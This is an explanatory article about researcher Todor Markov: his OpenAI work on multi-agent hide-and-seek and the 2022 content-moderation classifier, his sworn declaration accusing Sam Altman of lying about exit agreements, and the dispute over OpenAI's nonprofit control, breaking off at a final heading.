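# Todor Markov's criticism of Sam Altman and of OpenAI's restructuring

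## Who Todor Markov is and what he worked on at OpenAI

Todor Markov is a machine-learning researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later moved to its competitor Anthropic. He is known mainly for a three-page declaration, a written statement of facts made to a court under penalty of perjury, which became public in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It accompanied an amicus brief, a filing by people who are not parties to a lawsuit, from twelve former OpenAI employees. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes Markov calling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the agreements that departing staff had to sign, and calling the company's Charter a "smoke screen."

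### Career

Almost all the evidence about Markov's career comes from author lists and credits, which show what he worked on but not when he joined OpenAI or what job he held there.

The earliest record of Markov's work at OpenAI dates from September 2019, when he was third of seven authors on a well-known experiment in reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents were rewarded for staying hidden or for spotting the other team, and they learned to use the objects without ever being rewarded for touching them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and the hiders soon began locking the ramps away at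 the edge of the play area. The researchers thought no new strategies would follow. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box in place before they built.

Markov contributed less to the paper than his place in the author list might suggest. According to the paper's first footnote, he created the object-handling tasks in a set of tests of whether skills from hide-and-seek carried over to other problems, helped a colleague with a comparison method, and prepared the code for public release. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned slightly faster or finished with slightly higher scores on a number of the tests.

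By 2022 Markov was working on safety, with the content moderation research described below. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him under five headings: pretraining data, model safety, safety and policy evaluations, adversarial testing (trying to provoke the model into bad behavior) and the system card (a document on the model's risks). The lists are alphabetical, so they don't show how much each person did. Six other people on the system card list later signed the amicus brief with him: Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright.

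The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists Markov as a core contributor under "Preparedness, Safety, Policy," which is his latest known credit at OpenAI. He worked on that model but may have left the company before the card came out.

In April 2025 Goldman described him as a researcher at Anthropic. The technology news site Futurism also reported the move and noted that former OpenAI staff concerned about safety and ethics had helped to found the company. Neither account gives the date of the move, his team or the subject of his work there. His exact dates at OpenAI are unclear, but he was there by September 2019 and had left by April 2025.

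### How OpenAI was organized

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Fortune (2025) describes its original goal as building better-than-human AI that benefits humanity. In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that commits it to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. In the Charter, AGI means AI that can act largely on its own and do most work of economic value better than people can. It also commits OpenAI to put safety research ahead of racing and to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power."

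In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit so that it could take money from investors. Under this capped-profit structure, investors' returns had a limit, and anything above it was to go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had the legal power to direct the company, which is what "nonprofit control" means in the dispute that followed. This control is different from ownership, because a nonprofit could hold a large block of shares in a company and still be unable to tell it what to do.

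All of Markov's traceable work at OpenAI dates from after the 2019 change, so the organization he knew was already a hybrid, with investors to satisfy and a Charter that was supposed to come first. In his declaration, quoted by Futurism, he wrote that the Charter was "positioned as the foundational document guiding all of our strategic decisions."

### The 2022 moderation paper

Markov's best-known paper is about how to detect harmful text automatically when almost none of the text is harmful. OpenAI released it in August 2022 alongside a tool for developers, the Moderation endpoint. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a developer could send text to the tool and learn whether it was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm. The tool was free for content generated with OpenAI's models and did not support monitoring of other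 traffic.

The full paper appeared at an academic conference the following year. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how they built the tool's classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Three of the eight authors, Markov, Chong Zhang and Lilian Weng, share equal credit. Another author, Steven Adler, later signed the same court brief as Markov. Adler led safety and governance work at OpenAI, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities, according to *Steven Adler*, a profile from the AI safety research program MATS.

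The main obstacle was that some kinds of harmful content were rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, and only 0.017%, or roughly one in 6,000, contained hateful threats. Labeling prompts at random would have meant reading thousands to find a single threat to train on. Instead, the team trained a rough model and then repeatedly used the latest model to find likely examples in real traffic, had people label them, and trained a better model on the result.

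The team needed a taxonomy before it could label any text. It has five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have subcategories by severity. Hateful content, for example, ranges from neutral mentions of a group and quotations for commentary, both of which are acceptable, through derogatory stereotypes to threats and calls for violence. The subcategories also reduce disagreement among labelers, because fewer texts fall on an unclear boundary.

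The team checked the labeling regularly. Annotators and OpenAI's own auditors met to go over borderline cases, and the team rewrote the instructions afterwards. Accuracy was a poor measure of the annotators' work, since a person who marked every text as safe would almost always be right. For each category, the auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired, to find false alarms, and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50% of being undesired, to find misses. The team also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. Where model and label disagreed, auditors checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the sample proved wrong, annotators relabeled the whole disputed set.

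The method centers on active learning, in which a model helps choose which examples people should label. The team took a large random sample of production traffic (the text that customers process through OpenAI's service), masked personal information and scored every text with the latest model. It then chose some texts for labeling at random, some because they scored high for a category, and some because they scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

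To test how much this helped, Markov and colleagues ran the procedure for three rounds, and ran a parallel version that selected texts purely at random. Each round chose about 2,000 texts out of 500,000. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the texts chosen by active learning and 0.03% of the random ones. For a batch of 2,000, the arithmetic is:

- active learning: 2,000 × 0.0067 ≈ 13 examples
- random sampling: 2,000 × 0.0003 = 0.6 examples

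The paper reports this as a 22-fold improvement. That figure is probably rough, because if the percentages cover all three rounds, the random figure is based on about two examples. The evidence for the wider pattern is much stronger. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the gain was at least tenfold in every category.

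Some categories were so rare that even active learning found too few examples, so the team had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write synthetic ones from templates that varied the narrator, setting and style. Earlier versions of the classifier had also rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. To correct this bias, the team generated pairs of sentences in which the same insult applied either to a group of people or to an object such as a black blanket. The pairs were meant to teach the model that neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. Performance fell, however, when the team added a large quantity of unchecked synthetic text.

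The classifier was a small GPT model with its final layer replaced by eight output "heads," each of which scores one category. Five heads cover the top-level categories. The other three cover the most severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. One version could not reliably distinguish hatred of black people from dislike of black cats. Before each release, staff tried to find inputs that the new model would misclassify, and added what they found to the next round of training data.

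### How well it worked

The paper's main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful texts but also more harmless ones. The area under the curve summarizes that trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

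By this measure, adding data from real traffic helped the most. On a validation set drawn from production, a model trained only on public data scored 0.417 for hateful content. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labeled production examples raised it to 0.843.

The authors also compared their model with Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic comments from Google's Jigsaw unit.

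| Test set and label | OpenAI model | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set, hateful | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.647 | 0.596 |
| Stormfront forum, hate | 0.905 | 0.875 |
| Jigsaw, identity hate | 0.689 | 0.664 |
| Jigsaw, insult | 0.855 | 0.881 |
| Jigsaw, obscene | 0.835 | 0.950 |
| Jigsaw, threat | 0.614 | 0.749 |
| Jigsaw, toxic | 0.930 | 0.977 |
| TweetEval, offensive | 0.702 | 0.792 |

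The headline result, 0.797 for OpenAI's model against 0.691 for Perspective, comes from a test set that OpenAI labeled with its own taxonomy, and "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" says that the model's lead there is no surprise. The TweetEval and Stormfront results for hate are better evidence, because neither dataset was in the training data. OpenAI's model still won on both, by smaller margins. Perspective did better on four of the five Jigsaw labels and on offensive tweets, even though half of Jigsaw's training data had gone into OpenAI's model. This is partly because the definitions differed. OpenAI's taxonomy had no category for "toxic," for instance. The results suggest that OpenAI had built a better detector of hate speech, but not of everything Perspective was designed to find.

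Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the model could give a text a higher hate score because it contained the word "gay," or a higher sexual score because it contained the word "her." Synthetic examples reduced this demographic bias but did not remove it. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the model in those languages. The taxonomy also reflected data from a largely American context.

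### Content classifiers since then

The 2022 model learned its rules from labeled examples, so changing the policy required new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), which thanks Markov in its acknowledgments, describes a different approach, in which GPT-4 applies the written policy to a small set of examples that policy experts have already labeled. Disagreements between GPT-4 and the experts pointed to unclear wording in the policy, which the experts then fixed. OpenAI reported that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

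The endpoint kept its fixed categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a successor that handles images as well as text. It does 42% better on an internal test in 40 languages, a direct response to one of the original's weaknesses. Markov is not among those credited, but OpenAI's developer documentation still refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of the method.

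Today's classifiers include both fixed-category models and models that read a written policy each time they run. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven existing systems, of which six have predefined policies, including OpenAI's endpoint, and three take the policy as an input, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper's own model, also called CoPE, reads the policy too and can run on a single consumer graphics card. A platform that uses such a model can change its rules by editing a document, without the cycle of labeling and retraining that Markov's team had to build. Dave Willner, one of the paper's two lead authors, had led trust and safety for the GPT-4 launch at OpenAI and is listed next to Markov in the 2023 acknowledgments.

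## Markov's argument that Altman lied to employees

Markov's accusation concerns what Altman told staff in May 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticize it. Markov appears to have published nothing on the subject that year, and his account comes from his 2025 declaration.

### The events of May 2024

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Piper wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

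Altman responded the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said the matter embarrassed him. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

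OpenAI also held an all-hands meeting about the clause. According to Futurism, whose article draws on Markov's declaration, Altman said at the meeting that he had not known the clause existed. Futurism places the meeting just before Vox published leaked company documents, but does not give an exact date or report whether Markov attended.

Vox published those documents on May 22. According to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), they showed that OpenAI had pushed departing employees to sign or risk losing vested equity. One of the documents, which gave the company power to cancel that equity, had Altman's signature.

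OpenAI backed down the following day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from the clause, had promised them in writing that it would not cancel vested equity, and would drop the clause from its exit papers. The release did not cover people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress the company had caused.

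### How the exit agreement worked

The pressure came from two documents that employees encountered years apart. The first governed their equity, which they held as units in a holding company called Aestas. On the standard schedule, a quarter of the units vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required anyone who left to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days or lose all their units, including the vested ones.

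A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so a new employee who read this clause had little reason to worry. The clause does not mention disparagement, but it requires a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company," which let OpenAI write the release and decide what else to put in it.

Employees saw the result when they resigned. In the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) used shortly before the scandal, a cover letter reminded them that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. The release itself ran to 25 numbered paragraphs, and the important ones worked together:

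- In return for signing, the employee kept the units they had already earned. The release offered no other payment.
- The employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements, and it also protected the company's officers, directors and investors.
- The employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and immediate family.
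- If the employee broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal costs.
- The offer lapsed after seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60.

The release preserved rights under federal labor law that an employee cannot sign away, and it allowed people to file charges with government agencies and cooperate with their investigations. But it did not protect a former researcher who wanted to tell a journalist that OpenAI was neglecting safety.

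Early in their time at OpenAI, staff accepted a duty to sign a release later. Futurism mistakenly wrote that they had to sign the non-disparagement agreement itself at that early stage. The secrecy clause then kept former employees from warning current ones. This helps explain how Markov, who had been at OpenAI since at least 2019, could have learned of the clause only in 2024.

OpenAI could also pressure employees without canceling their equity. Because it was a private company, employees could generally sell their units only in tender offers, occasional sales that the company organized or approved. Under the Aestas agreement, the company's manager decided who could take part. Vox reported that when one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned that he would be shut out of future sales. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. The promises that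 Bloomberg reported on May 23 covered cancellation and the duty of silence, but not this power over sales.

### Did Altman lie?

Markov's argument, as the press accounts quote and paraphrase it, has five steps:

1. OpenAI tied vested equity to a promise of silence.
2. Altman told employees that he had not known about this.
3. Documents with his signature showed that he had.
4. He therefore lied to employees.
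5. He was therefore probably lying to them about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter.

The documents establish step 1. OpenAI's main reply, reported by Quartz, was that it had "never" taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. That may well be true, and it matters to anyone who refused. But most of those who left did sign, so OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat against them.

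Step 2 is complicated because there are three versions of what Altman denied. In his public post, he denied knowing about the equity provision and mentioned non-disparagement agreements without claiming to be surprised by them. According to Futurism's paraphrase, he denied at the meeting that he knew about the non-disparagement clause. In the declaration, which Goldman quotes, Markov accused him of lying about "the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the whole practice. No transcript of the meeting is public, so the post is the only version in Altman's own words.

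This affects step 3. Altman signed the Aestas agreement of April 10, 2023, as chief executive of OpenAI GP, the entity that managed the holding company, and again on behalf of its members. The agreement includes the power to cancel vested units and to choose who may sell. Altman's post is therefore hard to reconcile with the agreement, because 13 months after signing it he denied knowing about a provision for cancelling equity. His denial at the meeting, if Futurism reported it correctly, is easier to defend, since the clause he signed refers only to a release.

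Other executives signed the documents that set out the terms. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Kwon, then the general counsel, signed the cover letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Gizmodo reported the same signatories and noted that the documents complicated the executives' claims of ignorance.

Step 4 depends on what Altman knew, which the documents show less clearly than what he should have known. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many such agreements on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. Altman's post fits this explanation, since he admitted that he should have known.

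There are also good reasons to doubt Altman. Equity was a large part of what OpenAI paid its staff, and the threat to it was company policy for years. In an internal message leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month before. At least some of Altman's senior colleagues therefore knew of the problem before Vox did. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

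A third possibility is that Altman neither remembered the clause nor checked. The accusation was serious and concerned his employees' savings, and he could have asked a lawyer whether he had signed anything relevant. If he issued a flat denial without checking, he was careless with the truth, but he did not tell the direct lie that Markov alleges. The public evidence does not rule this out. It is reasonable for Markov to suspect that Altman "directly lied", but he stated it as a fact.

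### From one lie to a pattern

Even if Altman did lie about the exit agreements, step 5 is a large leap. Markov wrote, as quoted by Futurism, that Altman was "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics." A single lie is evidence of habitual lying only to the extent that habitual liars are more likely than other people to tell it. A usually honest person might also deny an embarrassing fact during a scandal.

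Markov's inference has some support. Altman allegedly lied to the same audience that received the Charter's promises, about something that audience cared about a great deal. The alleged lie was also easy to expose, and documents exposed it within days. If Altman was willing to lie when he could be caught so easily, he might be more willing to lie about his own sincerity, which nobody can check. But the ease of exposure also counts against step 4, because a calculating liar would have avoided a denial that documents he had signed could contradict.

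Altman's commitment to the Charter is also harder to judge than whether he knew of a clause on a given day, because a commitment can be sincere when someone makes it and give way later under pressure from investors and competitors. For example, the cover page of the Aestas agreement put OpenAI's mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit, but a clause 51 pages in let the company cancel its employees' earnings. This could be cynicism, or lawyers may have drafted the two parts for different purposes.

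Fortune (2024) mentions a closer parallel, the revelation that OpenAI had not kept a promise to give proper resources to a key safety team. This is direct evidence of how seriously the company took a safety commitment. The broken promise supports Markov's distrust, but it does not prove that anyone lied when making it.

The best support for step 5 comes from people who worked closely with Altman and had formed their views before the exit agreements became public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details at the time. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later quoted the board's statement in a letter urging California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI.

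Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman gave more detail when they testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland. Helen Toner said there was no single cause for the firing but "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, his candor and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of pitting executives against one another.

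Two more former colleagues gave similar evidence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman told it, according to Futurism.

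Three of these four witnesses, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, took part in the decision to fire Altman, so their accounts are not independent. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. All three had reason to defend what they had done, though Sutskever later regretted his part in the firing and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did this to keep the company from being destroyed, which does not mean he had decided the memo was wrong.

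Altman rejected the accusations. Under cross-examination by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The television station KEYT quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied that there had surely been some time in his life when he had not, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* (2026). He denied telling lies to advance his business interests.

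At the trial, Molo challenged Altman over his public testimony to a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. His Senate answer may have been accurate about direct ownership, but it omitted this interest, which the senators would probably have wanted to know about.

The defense presented its own evidence on how Altman had run the company. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that OpenAI called three experts to answer Musk's specialist in nonprofit governance. But expert opinion on governance can't settle whether Altman told the truth to particular people. The verdict for OpenAI didn't settle that either. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that it came after the defense argued that Musk had sued too late.

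The testimony makes it more likely that Altman misled colleagues more than once, and it supports step 5 much better than the exit agreements alone do. But most of it is about his dealings with directors and senior executives, and none of the testimony described here shows that he was insincere about the Charter.

### Markov as a witness

Markov had a conflict of interest when he made the declaration, because by then he worked for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investment. At the trial, Molo raised accusations that people including Anthropic's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had made against Altman. A researcher at Anthropic might hear a lot of criticism of Altman and little in his defense.

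Markov told Goldman that "a large fraction" of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. People rarely make sworn statements that could cost them their savings unless they believe them. It is not publicly known whether he also held equity in Anthropic, which could have offset some of the loss.

This is a good reason to think that Markov was sincere, but he could still be wrong. The threat of a perjury charge discourages people from inventing facts. It does less to prevent mistakes about what someone else was thinking, and Markov's claim that Altman lied depends on what Altman was thinking. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman when Goldman asked about the filing.

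Very little of the argument depends on Markov's word. The exit papers, the Aestas agreement and Altman's post are all public, and Markov has not claimed any private knowledge of what Altman knew. His account is the main source only for what Altman told employees at the all-hands meeting. A recording or another attendee's notes would show whether Altman denied knowing about the threat to equity, which he had signed, or only about the clause that demanded silence.

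## Markov's case for nonprofit control of OpenAI

Markov made his accusation against Altman to support a broader argument that OpenAI's nonprofit had to keep its legal power over the company. Eleven other former employees joined him in making that argument in the brief that his declaration accompanied. He also made a harsher claim of his own about the Charter, and that claim is hard to reconcile with the group's position.

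### The December 2024 plan

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed the plan that the group opposed. It would turn OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The stated purpose would be OpenAI's mission, and the PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would lose its power to direct the company. In return, it would get shares at a price set by independent financial advisers, and it would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not mention the Charter in the announcement.

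OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares. The pressure increased in spring 2025 because OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*.

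### The former employees' brief

On April 11, 2025, the twelve asked for permission to file their brief in Musk's lawsuit, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was hearing in federal court in California. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them. The twelve were Markov, the six colleagues who shared his GPT-4 credit, and Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Jeffrey Wu. They had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, and Goldman noted that most had worked in safety, alignment research or policy.

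A declaration adds facts from a witness to the lawyer's argument in a brief, so Markov could give evidence about what he saw and heard at OpenAI, such as how managers had presented the Charter to staff. He could offer only an opinion on whether OpenAI's leaders had ever meant what the Charter said.

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes Markov's post on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk." The brief took Musk's side legally by opposing OpenAI's request to dismiss his suit. But people can want a plaintiff to win without sharing his motives, and Markov had money at stake on OpenAI's side. Former colleagues outside the group shared his objection to the restructuring. Jan Leike, who had resigned over his concerns about the company, wrote that giving up nonprofit control was "not what I signed up for." Miles Brundage, who had led AI policy at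 OpenAI, warned that the nonprofit was losing control.

### What OpenAI had promised

The group begins its argument with OpenAI's own statements. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described a company "fully controlled by the Nonprofit," whose directors had a duty to pursue safe and broadly beneficial AGI. The nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors," and only the nonprofit had the right to govern AGI. Altman said this structure let OpenAI put safety first while raising capital.

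Eighteen months later, one of OpenAI's reasons for the December plan was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." Altman had offered the Senate this same restriction as a safeguard. OpenAI had clearly made a promise, though it was entitled to change its mind.

The brief next argues that people relied on OpenAI's nonprofit control. According to Reuters, the former employees said that executives had repeatedly stressed its importance and that it had helped with recruitment. The Decoder reports that some staff had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of it, but gives no names or numbers. These claims depend on the former employees' word, though they are easy to believe because OpenAI was also telling Congress that nonprofit control was important.

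Breaking a promise is worse when people gave something up because they relied on it, but their reliance does not show that the promised arrangement was worth keeping. A company could owe its staff an apology, or even compensation, without having a duty to the public to keep a nonprofit in charge. The group therefore also had to show that the nonprofit's control did something that nothing else could.

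The brief argued that the Charter needs someone with both the power and the duty to enforce it. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors had both. Under the December plan, the nonprofit could vote its shares and spend its money, but it could not order the company to do anything. The brief, as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to this.

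### The promise to assist a competitor

The group's best example was a clause in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years. The clause was meant to prevent a race in which nobody had time for safety.

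An example with invented figures shows why shareholders would object. Suppose a competitor meets the condition, and OpenAI has a 20% chance of overtaking it by continuing to race. OpenAI would be worth $2 trillion if it won and $100 billion if it lost or stepped aside.

- Keep racing: 0.2 × $2,000 billion + 0.8 × $100 billion = $480 billion
- Step aside: $100 billion

The brief predicted that shareholders in control would want OpenAI to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so." Shareholders would expect to lose $380 billion by keeping the promise. Racing might make a catastrophe more likely, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

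A nonprofit bound by the Charter would weigh racing differently. Under the Charter, OpenAI fulfills its mission if its work helps someone else build safe and beneficial AGI, so the nonprofit would not count a careful competitor's success as a loss. It would still take full account of the added danger from racing.

The cap on investors' returns also reduced their incentive to race. If investors in the example could receive no more than $500 billion in total, racing would be worth $180 billion to them, and they would lose only $80 billion by stepping aside. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited both the clause and the cap as parts of the company's structure that gave it good incentives. The December plan would have replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no cap.

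But the clause was never a strong commitment. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and it could easily find fault with a competitor. The nonprofit also had a financial reason to race, because it would receive any profit above the cap. Nonprofit control made it possible for OpenAI to keep the promise, but far from certain that it would.

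### The "smoke screen"

The group treated nonprofit control as a real safeguard that OpenAI now wanted to remove. Markov's own declaration, which Goldman quotes, was harsher. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as a smoke screen "to attract and retain idealistic talent," and that the Charter had provided "no real check on OpenAI's growth and its pursuit of AGI." The restructuring plan further convinced him that the Charter and the mission had been a "facade" all along.

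Markov claims both that the Charter did not restrain OpenAI and that OpenAI's leaders used it to deceive people. The second claim is about motives, and a plan from 2024 is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2018.

OpenAI's rapid growth is not enough to support even the claim about effects. The Charter says OpenAI will need "substantial resources" and must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," so a company that followed it faithfully might also have grown fast. Better evidence would be a decision that the Charter should have stopped but did not. The passages journalists quoted from the declaration do not identify one.

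A later change supports Markov better. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, contains no promise to step aside for a safer project. OpenAI does say in it that it expects to work with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is a looser commitment. OpenAI had by then abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control, so the nonprofit was still formally in charge when OpenAI dropped the promise. This counts against the group's view that nonprofit control protects the Charter.

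If the Charter never restrained OpenAI, the reason to keep the nonprofit in control is not obvious. Like Markov, Public Citizen thought the nonprofit had failed, but it drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that the nonprofit had "completely failed to uphold its nonprofit mission" and had therefore disqualified itself from continuing as a nonprofit.

The press accounts do not quote an answer from Markov. The best one available, which is an inference and not something he is known to have said, is that the Charter is a promise and nonprofit control is the legal means of enforcing it. Someone who thinks OpenAI's leaders ignored the promise has more reason to keep the means of enforcement, in case a more determined board wants to use it. The promise to assist a competitor was written for the last stage before AGI, so the fact that nobody had invoked it by 2025 is weak evidence about whether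 it would ever matter. The nonprofit would also find it very hard to regain control after giving it up.

The events of November 2023 are the main evidence against this answer. The nonprofit's board used its greatest power by firing Altman, but he was back within days, after what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls an "unprecedented employee revolt" and heavy pressure from investors. Legal control is much weaker if staff can leave and investors can withdraw their money. However, the board had explained itself badly, and it might have kept more support if it had made its case in public. Nonprofit control was a weak safeguard, but that justifies giving it up only if the replacement is better.

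### Would a PBC have been enough?

OpenAI responded to the brief by saying that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same." It added that a PBC was "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic," where some of the former employees now worked, and Musk's xAI.

The first part was true but did not answer the former employees' objection. They said that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would close, and OpenAI's own plan confirmed the loss of control.

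PBC status does have some value. In an ordinary company, directors may feel obliged to accept whatever pays shareholders most. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), said Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. PBC status is meant to free directors from that obligation. By the same logic, the directors of an OpenAI PBC could lawfully have stopped competing with a safer project.

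But nothing would have made them do it. When OpenAI announced the plan, The News International reported that a PBC's board has to "balance" its mission against profit. The board need not put the mission first. Shareholders would also have kept their usual powers over the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors.

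xAI was a poor example for OpenAI to choose. It had given up its PBC status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, almost a year before OpenAI cited it. OpenAI may not have known, since Fortune (2025) was still describing xAI as a PBC in May 2025. The episode shows how easily a company can drop the status, at least in Nevada, where xAI was registered. It also suggests that Musk was not defending a principle that he applied to his own company.

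Anthropic is a PBC, but it decided that this was not "enough for the governance challenges" it expected. It added a trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose and remove some of its directors. The trust's share of the board was to grow to a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, by October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, one of them vacant. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can also stop some company decisions. OpenAI's December plan would also have made the company a PBC, but it included no comparable body.

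Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the trust agreement is not public. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters, as Stokel-Walker reported. No one has yet seen the trust overrule the company on a decision that would cost it a lot of money. The former employees' worry about shareholders therefore partly applies to Anthropic, where Markov works.

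### What a former charity owes

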